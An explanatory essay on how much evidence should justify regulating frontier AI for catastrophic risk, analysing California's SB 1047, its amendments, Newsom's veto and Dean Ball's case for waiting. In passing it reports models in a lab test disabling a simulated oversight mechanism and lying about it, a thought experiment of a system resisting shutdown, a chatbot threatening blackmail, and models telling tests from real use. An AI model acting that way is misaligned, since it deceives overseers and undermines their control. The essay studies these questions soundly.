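# Evidence and Speculative Catastrophic Risk in AI Regulation

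## The question and the kinds of evidence involved

Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have considered bills that would place legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The bills respond to the fear that a future model might help someone make a biological weapon or disable the systems that run a power grid, and that a great many people might die. No one has shown that a model has contributed to such an event. Legislators therefore have to decide whether arguments about something that has not happened, some of which rest on imagined cases and forecasts, can justify a legal duty.

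The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power or money spent on training them. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single event with mass casualties or very large damage, and each law sets its own thresholds. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, a California bill, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

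Many AI risks do not raise this difficulty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, lists scams, sexual images made without consent and biased outputs among the risks with clear evidence of harm. It lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (a system operating outside any person's control) among the risks whose evidence is growing but still unclear. Some experts who read that evidence think such harms are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could arrive within months.

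### Standard, burden and duty

Critics of early legislation argue that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation, an objection the Assembly committee reports in nearly those words. This objection raises three questions. The first is how strong the evidence must be, which is the evidential standard. The second is whether the state must show danger or the developer must show safety, which is the burden of proof. The third is which duty the evidence must support, since "regulation" covers duties ranging from publishing a document to keeping a product off the market.

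The burden of proof can decide whether safeguards are required, even when the evidence is the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in 2023, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The tests gave no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level of weapons-related capability at which Anthropic's own policy requires stricter safeguards, but the company could not rule out that further testing would show it had. Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards, so in effect it required itself to show safety. If a regulator had needed to prove danger before ordering those safeguards, the same test results would not have supported an order.

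The evidence needed depends just as much on which duty the law imposes. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but set no particular standard for doing so. If the feared risk turns out not to exist, a publication duty will mostly have wasted staff time, while a ban on release will have deprived everyone of a useful product. Someone can coherently hold that today's evidence is strong enough to justify the publication duty but far too weak to justify the ban.

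Lawmakers can also write a conditional duty, which takes effect only if a stated test result or event occurs. Researchers and companies often call this an if-then commitment. The legislature then has to decide only what result would be alarming, and later testing or events show whether it occurs.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Evidence-based policy in medicine has often prioritised randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues define evidence more broadly for AI, because the science of testing models is immature, and they include historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. This comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and AI has no comparably strong theory that would let anyone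 calculate what the next model will do. So even under a broad definition, it matters which kind of evidence someone is offering. Seven kinds come up in the dispute, ranging from imagined cases to actual harm.

A thought experiment is an imagined case that tests what follows from stated assumptions. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control long before any machine was capable of it. A common thought experiment supposes a highly capable system whose goal differs slightly from the one its makers intended. The system resists shutdown because it cannot reach its goal once it has lost power. Such reasoning can support the conditional claim that a system with certain properties would be dangerous, but it does not establish whether any real system has those properties.

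A scenario describes a sequence of events leading to an outcome, and its author offers it as possible or likely. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. In the first, progress stalls and systems still need substantial human help. In the second, progress slows, and systems are useful assistants. In the third, progress continues, and systems complete professional tasks that might take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until systems match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The OECD treats all four as plausible but does not say how probable each one is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A scenario is only the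 first part. It can justify contingency planning and suggest precautions worth studying, but a legislature cannot determine from it alone how much cost to impose.

Trend projection extends a measured trend into the future. In late 2025, AI systems succeeded about 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and the length of such tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if this continued, systems would handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. The projection could be too high or too low, since some experts expect shortages of data and energy to slow progress, while others expect it to speed up once AI systems contribute to AI research. Such projections support expectations about capability and give a legislature some lead time. They are much weaker evidence about harm, partly because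 the tasks leave out the incomplete information and shared resources of real work, and partly because nobody knows how to estimate casualties from the length of the programming tasks AI can complete.

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers produce the feared behaviour under conditions they control. In one experiment, models given a goal to achieve "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when the researchers confronted them about it. Such a result proves that at least one real system behaves this way in at least one setting. It can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the experimenters built the setting to bring it out. Bengio and colleagues add that such attempts typically fail in basic ways or are detected. Still, the evidence has changed, because behaviour that was once only imagined has now been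 observed in a laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, told the publication Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

Controlled trials compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In a trial that Anthropic published in 2025, models without the relevant safeguards substantially helped people with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. Earlier trials had found small effects or none, and the results were generally not statistically significant, but those trials had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers. Researchers have to extrapolate from stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic trial might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. A trial can support a causal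 claim about a given model, group of people and task. Its results also become outdated quickly, so a null result for last year's model is poor evidence about next year's.

The next kind of evidence is real incidents that caused no serious harm. An early version of a leading chatbot sent a user a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin them, which nobody had designed it to do. Transformer cites a more serious case, the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attacks fell far short of catastrophe, but they happened outside the laboratory. Such incidents show that failures and misuse can get past the safeguards in place. They do not show how bad the worst case could be, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the chatbot's threats foreshadow anything more harmful.

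There is no example of a realised AI catastrophe. One would settle whether such an event is possible, but investigators would still have to show that it would not have happened without the model, and harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices. This evidence would also come too late for a law meant to prevent the first catastrophe.

Evidence closer to the harm is not necessarily more useful. A statute passed today will govern the models of 2028, and a legislator can learn little about those from a careful trial on a 2025 model. A projection is weak evidence, but it at least concerns the later models.

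### Marginal risk and uplift

Marginal risk is the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, a model that answers questions about pathogens adds little risk if a search engine gives the same answers just as readily. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers centre their thinking on marginal risk.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises six steps that Kapoor and colleagues set out for assessing the risk added by open foundation models, whose weights anyone can download. The analyst identifies a threat, assesses the risk that exists without such models, reviews the defences already in place, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.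 The framework does not specify how much added risk is too much.

Any estimate of added risk depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include today's AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the developer's own or only those of its competitors. If companies could also count the models they expect rivals to release, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope in which progressively more dangerous models become acceptable. For example, ten successive releases that each increase a risk by 10% leave it about 2.6 times as high as it was, although no single release looks alarming. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also asks for the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is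 far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that AI would newly create, such as a system escaping control, there is no earlier level to subtract.

A demand for proof of marginal risk cannot be fully met for future models, because developers and regulators can, at best, measure marginal risk for models that exist. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) observes that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be speculative to some degree.

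Uplift, a narrower concept, is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when a model helps, measured against a baseline such as internet access alone. High uplift does not always mean high marginal risk. A model might greatly improve a novice's laboratory planning without adding any risk if the novice still cannot obtain the equipment or the regulated materials, and some experts think those barriers remain significant. Measured uplift can also understate the risk. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (each attack is more likely to succeed), volume uplift (attackers can launch more attacks) and target uplift (they can attack larger and better-defended victims). In a simple model, expected yearly damage equals the number of attacks times the chance of success times the loss per success.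 If AI doubles all three, damage rises eightfold, but a trial that measured only the success rate would show a doubling.

### The evidence dilemma

Leading AI models improve from month to month, but major legislation usually takes years, and so can research on a technology's effects on society. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. They write that policymakers who act too early "risk implementing ineffective or even harmful interventions", while waiting for conclusive evidence "can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks". They add that early action can entrench measures that do not work.

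The first edition, published in 2025 and quoted by both Bommasani and colleagues and the Assembly committee, worded this differently. It said that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advanced suddenly. The newer passage describes the drawbacks of acting early more severely and those of waiting more mildly. The difference is one of emphasis, but people on both sides cite the dilemma as an authority, and the edition they choose affects which side it seems to favour.

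Evidence is limited partly because science is slow, and partly because developers keep many of their internal test results to themselves. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. An absence of evidence is therefore reassuring if competent outsiders have searched thoroughly, but hardly informative if nobody outside the company could have searched. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes the related political point that vague calls for more evidence can stall action.

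Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and their dilemma is about when to act, leaving open what to do. California had to decide both in 2024 when it considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of frontier models to take precautions against catastrophic harms before any had occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September after a public argument about evidence, liability and timing.

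People take four positions in that argument. Some want the state to wait until someone has demonstrated the danger. Others want it to act before any harm has occurred, since the harm may be irreversible. A third group would start by requiring disclosure and testing, which produce some of the missing evidence. A fourth wants developers to answer for harm in court after it happens, without the state enforcing precautions beforehand. These positions can't be ranked by how seriously they take the danger, because a supporter of liability may find it as credible as a supporter of early action does and object only to letting a regulator decide in advance how much care is enough.

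## What SB 1047 would have required, and why it was vetoed

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the text changed a lot before it reached the governor. Legislators amended it five times between June 5 and August 22 alone, according to *Bill Texts*, a list of versions from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, so an objection to one version does not always apply to another.

### Which models and harms the bill covered

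The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model would have counted if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. The smallest computing cluster the bill regulated could perform 10^20 operations per second, so it would have needed about 12 days at full speed to reach the operations threshold. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

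No known model reached the bill's computing threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of it. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that the model behind ChatGPT could cause the kind of harm the bill addressed. Legislators therefore had no test results from any covered model and relied on evidence from smaller models and expectations about larger ones.

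Critical harm was the bill's term for the outcomes that developers had to guard against. It covered four kinds of harm, if a covered model or a derivative of one "caused or materially enabled" them:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
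- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is comparably severe.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether, say, twenty deaths were enough.

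The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. It also excluded harm done by other software, unless the covered model had materially contributed to that software's ability to do it. Harm counted only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is unsigned and favourable to the bill, explains that judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

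The exclusion for public information was the bill's version of a marginal-risk test. The introduced bill had a broader test, which counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly committee narrowed it because the bill might not have covered a robot that stabbed people, since its maker could have used a knife just as easily. The committee acknowledged that the narrower wording was also imperfect, because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI. A model that assembles scattered public facts into a working plan would have been harder still to classify. An ordinary person could find each fact but perhaps not the plan, and the bill did not settle whether "the information" meant the facts or the plan.

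### What a developer would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to put protections in place against its theft and misuse, including by highly skilled and well-resourced attackers. The developer would also have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model it controlled. When deciding whether to shut down, it would have had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure.

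Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that other programmers would be unlikely to build on a model that someone could switch off (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). The bill's final wording addressed most of this concern for open models, because a developer does not control the copies that other people have downloaded. Customers using a model on the developer's own servers could still have faced a shutdown.

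The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections and testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and state when the developer would order a shutdown. It had to be written so that an outsider could check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and give the state Attorney General the full text on request. The bill prescribed no particular test or passing score, so each developer would have chosen its own.

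Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. The same duties would have applied before a company used the model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

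The strictest duty, which applied at the same stage, barred a developer from using or releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's first use or release, and every year afterwards. The statement would have had to assess which critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted audit report. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). An incident would have counted only if it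 "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. The Attorney General could have sued over violations, but most fines would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Most of these duties applied because of a model's size, without any finding that it was dangerous. The ban on release, however, applied only if something about the particular model made the risk unreasonable.

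### How the required showing changed

The version Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required much stronger evidence of safety. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer that made the determination before training had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury.

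A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers could still train and release their models if they took the listed precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. The bill also offered a shortcut for any model expected to score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than one that already had a determination or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. This shortcut did not help companies trying to build the most capable model yet.

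By June, the exemption had become the "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer needed "reasonable assurance", which did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A developer that made a good-faith error would be excused if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

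In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer had to claim it before training but could find out what the model was capable of only by training it. The Chamber was right that this evidence would be missing, and a claim made before training could rest only on comparison with weaker models or on a forecast. But the bill's text does not support the Chamber's conclusion that it prevented companies from training frontier models "altogether", because a company without the exemption could train once it had taken the precautions, and could test for the exemption again afterwards.

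The committee removed the exemption, reasoning that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely. The term "reasonable assurance" remained in the description of the safety protocol until a later amendment replaced it with "reasonable care".

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Committee's text, June 2024 | Final, August 2024 |
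|---|---|---|---|
| Main showing | The developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or it accepts further duties | The protocol gives "reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | The developer takes "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| No release if there is an unreasonable risk that | a person "may be able to" use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm | the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm | the model "will" cause or materially enable a critical harm |
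| Formal statement | Certification, under penalty of perjury for a safety determination made before training | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, but not a condition of release |

Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It concerns the developer's conduct, whereas reasonable assurance concerns the model. A careful developer could therefore be wrong about its model without breaking the law. The final bill listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated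 the risks.

Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the common law of torts already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. They read the final bill as mostly clarifying this duty. They also report the objection from critics that AI safety had no settled best practices by which to judge developers. The objection has some force, since comparing a developer with similar ones is a weak test if all of them are careless. But the comparison was only one factor in judging reasonable care, so a court could still have found them all careless.

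The release ban also became easier to comply with. A laboratory test can show that a person "may be able to" misuse a model, but whether there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will" enable a catastrophe also depends on the likelihood that someone with the intent and the materials would try, which no test of the model measures.

### One ambiguous test under two versions

Suppose a developer called Halden has spent $150 million on computing power to train a model above the threshold. It recruits 60 people without laboratory experience to attempt a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. With the model's help, 12 of 30 people succeed, compared with 8 of 30 with internet access alone. The difference is 13 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +37 points. The result is compatible with both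 no uplift and a large uplift.

Under the February version, Halden could not make a positive safety determination on this evidence. It would have to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety, and its own data are consistent with a large effect. It would also have to consider what experts could get from the model after fine-tuning it. A larger trial might help. If the model really made no difference, 300 people in each group would narrow the uncertainty to about 7 points either way. Halden would still have to argue that success on a stand-in task is adequate evidence about real weapons. Relying on a trial whose weakness another developer had already identified would make the determination unreasonable.

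Without the determination, Halden could still release the model, but it would have to install reasonable safeguards against misuse and certify every year which hazardous capabilities the model might have. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Under the final version, Halden would have to show that it had assessed the danger, recorded the trial so that others could repeat it, and responded with appropriate care, but it would not have to rule anything out. If the result was unclear, Halden would probably need to run a follow-up study or add safeguards strong enough to make the answer matter less. If similar companies responded to unclear results with stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Halden would find it hard to defend a release without them. Halden could also point out that any harm from publicly accessible information did not count.

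Halden might release the same model with the same safeguards under either version, but the two versions treat doubt about the model differently. Under the February version, doubt was enough to deny Halden the exemption. Under the final text, Halden would have owed the duties whatever its test showed, but doubt alone would not have proved a violation. The bill did not change the usual burden of proof in a civil case, so the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that Halden had been careless or that the risk was unreasonable. Halden could not have protected itself by avoiding tests, because the bill required an assessment and a court could have considered how rigorous it was.

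### Regulating applications, and regulating by size

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that law should regulate the applications of AI rather than a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a sales letter, summarise a medical record or help plan an attack. Whoever builds a particular product knows its purpose and users, but the developer of the underlying model cannot foresee them all. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications" and would punish developers for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Kohler reports that opponents predicted it would hamper innovation by regulating how companies develop models rather than the harms caused by their use.

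This argument is persuasive for many harms. A regulator worried about biased hiring can inspect hiring software, and the same model poses no such problem when it writes poetry. But someone making a biological weapon will not seek a regulator's approval. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, argued that the risks of open models could not be remedied by "a trivial box-checking exercise", such as forbidding illegal activity in the terms of service. Regulating deployers also fails if thieves steal a model's weights, because thieves will not follow the rules. In these cases, only the developer can test and secure the model before it spreads.

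Ng's argument is stronger where the danger comes from what others do to a model after release. The June text made the original developer responsible even for copies that others had fine-tuned with almost a third of the computing power needed for a model to be covered by the bill. The Assembly committee doubted that this was possible. Using leaked figures that it called possibly unreliable, it estimated that the model behind ChatGPT had trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI reported changes in behaviour after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or one part in 65 million. The final bill handled this awkwardly. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, yet it still required the developer's tests to assess every kind of modification.

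Critics also objected to using size to decide which models the bill covered. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a huge one that mostly writes office documents. The bill could also cover harmless models, since the Assembly committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless".

The case for a size threshold is mainly practical. A developer can calculate computing power and cost before training begins, when there is no model to test. Under a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, every developer would have to test its models to find out whether the law applied. The $100 million floor would also have exempted startups and most universities. Exceeding the threshold would have required a developer to check whether its model was dangerous, without presuming that it was. The developer of a large model that proved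 harmless would still have had to complete testing, paperwork and an annual audit, but the ban on release would not have applied.

This defence does not help with small models that are dangerous. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year in light of technical developments and scientific literature, but it could not change the $100 million floor. The committee acknowledged that if training became cheap enough for dangerous models to fall below that figure, the legislature might have to act again. The introduced bill had no cost floor and also covered models that performed about as well as those above the computing threshold. Legislators dropped that coverage, which made the rule easier to apply. Even the introduced bill would have missed a narrow biological model below the computing threshold, because it covered such models only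 if they had similar general ability.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. After later amendments, the Assembly passed it on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the final text the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which in the Assembly is 54 votes, six more than the bill received.

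Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, though he accepted much of its premise in his message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He was also willing to consider a California-only law if Congress did not act.

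Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Finally, he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

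Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models is a better argument for extending the bill to them than for rejecting it. After the veto, California had no such law for models of any size. The objection justifies a veto only if a false sense of security from the bill would have done more harm than the lack of safeguards, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

Newsom did not define "empirical trajectory analysis." The term most naturally means projecting trends in AI capabilities, such as performance on biology or hacking tasks, which can be done without waiting for a catastrophe. On this reading, Newsom's two demands are consistent, because the state can act on measured trends before a disaster happens.

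Newsom had some grounds for saying that SB 1047 lacked this basis. The bill's findings stated only that future AI "may also have the potential" to help create weapons of mass destruction, and they cited no measurements. Kohler notes that the bill's computing thresholds came from a federal executive order. The bill did not explain why danger should begin at 10^26 operations. But it provided for yearly updates to the thresholds, which would have let trends inform the law later, and its required testing would have produced some of the data. Newsom's real disagreement with the legislature may have been that the bill would have imposed duties before the analysis he wanted was done.

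Other phrases in the message suggest a stricter requirement. Newsom praised federal guidance against "demonstrable risks" and pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". If a risk becomes known only once it has caused harm, requiring known risks means waiting for the catastrophe, and the two demands conflict. They are compatible if a laboratory result or a trial showing uplift can demonstrate a risk. The message is consistent with either meaning.

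A trajectory analysis would also fit poorly with Newsom's wish to regulate AI by where and how it is used, because it tracks what models can do regardless of their use. If it showed that the largest models were approaching the ability to help build a weapon, it would support imposing duties on their developers, as SB 1047 proposed.

Newsom also did not distinguish between the bill's duties, although much less evidence is needed to justify requiring a company to publish its safety protocol than to justify banning a release. The ban already depended on evidence about the individual model. He did not specify what finding would have been enough or when the analysis had to be ready. Without such a standard or deadline, a governor could sincerely believe that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and still find the evidence insufficient every year.

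## The case for waiting until the danger is demonstrated

People who wanted California to wait were somewhat more specific than Newsom about what evidence would justify a law like SB 1047. They wanted evidence that real models were becoming able to cause a catastrophe, though few asked for one to happen first. They thought legislators would still have time to act once that evidence appeared.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made this argument most fully in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought the bill was premature because legislators were "stabbing in the dark", and that they could write rules to fit the most likely risks once they had evidence of what those were. Evidence of real danger would also probably prompt action by the federal government, which he considered better suited than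 California to regulate frontier models. He said he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence came soon.

Ball also worried about precedent. He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want legislatures to get used to regulating them based on "almost entirely speculative risks". Public policy is expensive, he argued, so the public needs reasonable assurance that a rule is worth its cost. AI researchers had wrongly believed before that human-level machines were close. Ball had hunches about whether they were wrong again, but he thought nobody's hunches were enough to justify a law.

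### The three beliefs

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that by the time the evidence was clear, it would be too late. According to Ball, that reply makes sense only to someone who believes that models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause harm on the scale the bill covered, that the dangerous models will be uncontrolled, and that policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

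Ball found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size and value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes just good enough to find valuable, badly defended targets could suddenly make very large losses possible. In biology, a model that can help make a weapon at all might help someone make the COVID virus more dangerous. Ball thought people overrated this risk, because an attacker also needs equipment and must complete many physical steps, but he conceded that a model could give a motivated group "meaningful uplift". His case therefore rests mainly on the other two beliefs.

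A model could escape control in four ways on his account, and an advocate of urgency needs only one of them:

- The most capable model is open from the start, so anyone can download it. Ball replied that closed companies led the field, and that releasing such a model would take billions of dollars and something close to fanaticism.
- A closed company controls its model badly. Ball replied that these companies monitor how customers use their models and cut off abusers. Getting past a model's safeguards usually leaves a pattern of activity that the company can detect. He admitted that no good statistics showed how quickly companies catch misuse.
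- Open developers such as Meta and the French company Mistral soon match a closed model that has proved dangerous, and release theirs anyway. Ball doubted that firms with investors, employees and a watching public would do this, and he praised Meta's testing of its Llama 3.1 model.
- A malicious actor builds the model. Ball thought only a state could readily afford to, and a hostile state would not fear a lawsuit from California's Attorney General.

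Even if a hostile state did build such a model, SB 1047 would not have stopped it, so that possibility is no argument for the bill.

Ball did not believe that governments would ignore a demonstrated danger. During the pandemic, American governments took control of much of daily life within weeks. The federal government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to seize a laboratory's computers and intellectual property. California's legislature had advanced SB 1047 without any demonstration of catastrophic capability, so he expected it to move faster after one.

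### Whether urgency needs all three

The argument depends on how probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance of a leap, a 30% chance that dangerous models are uncontrolled, and a 20% chance that governments stay indifferent. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%.

The three events are probably not independent. A sudden leap would catch companies before they had built safeguards for the new capability and give governments less time to notice. Suppose that after a leap the chance of poor control rises to 50%, and that if both happen the chance of government failure is 60%. The chance of all three is then 12%, five times as high as if they were independent, even though the overall chance of each event is unchanged. Ball considered the beliefs one at a time, which hides this effect.

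Ball also judged the four routes to an uncontrolled model one at a time, although each additional route raises the overall risk. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 34%. His essay also leaves out some routes that SB 1047 addressed. It covers customers misusing a closed model, but not thieves stealing its weights or a model causing harm on its own.

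A more basic problem is that the case for urgency depends on whether the time between persuasive evidence and the first catastrophe is shorter than the time it takes to pass a law and get companies to comply. That can happen without a sudden leap in capabilities or government indifference. A leap would shorten the warning, but so would steady progress if developers kept their test results private or legislators spent a year arguing about what the results meant. Governments that care a great deal can also act too late. SB 1047 took almost eight months from introduction to veto. Even if Newsom had signed it, the yearly audits would have started only in January 2026, about 23 months after Wiener introduced the bill, which is longer than the 6 to 18 months in Ball's essay.

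Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who doubted that the bill was worth its costs, did not share Ball's confidence in Washington. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said that regulation should be national, but that Congress was gridlocked on almost everything and this was unlikely to change. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for much more powerful AI, assumes that building the necessary institutions will take years. If so, a legislature that responds immediately to a demonstrated danger may still find that the state has nobody able to interpret a developer's test results.

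The pandemic is an awkward example for Ball because the virus was already killing people by the time governments acted, even though they acted within weeks. The Defense Production Act has a similar limit, since seizing a company's computers does not recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Part of the argument still holds. A catastrophe does require control to fail somewhere, and anyone who says it will soon be too late needs to explain why governments would be slow. Emergency powers can work faster than ordinary legislation. If warnings were likely to come years ahead, waiting would do little harm and would probably produce a better law. Events since 2024 can show whether governments responded as Ball expected, but they don't settle whether his reasoning was sound.

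Ball called the combination of beliefs unlikely, though "not literally impossible". But people buy insurance against unlikely events, so his argument also depended on the bill's costs outweighing a small chance of disaster. Like Newsom, he did not weigh the bill's duties separately.

### What would count as a demonstration

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* places several of the bill's critics in a broad coalition that wants evidence before governments adopt highly committal rules, but it warns against assuming that the coalition's members agree. They differ on what the evidence should show. Ball wanted "compelling evidence" that models could cause catastrophic harm, which a laboratory test or controlled trial could in principle provide.

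Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He published this in December, after the veto. He defines marginal risk unusually, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, and gives the example of early internet worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. A model that doubled the number of successful bank frauds might add no marginal risk by this definition, because bank fraud is an old kind of crime, though it would add a good deal by the ordinary one.

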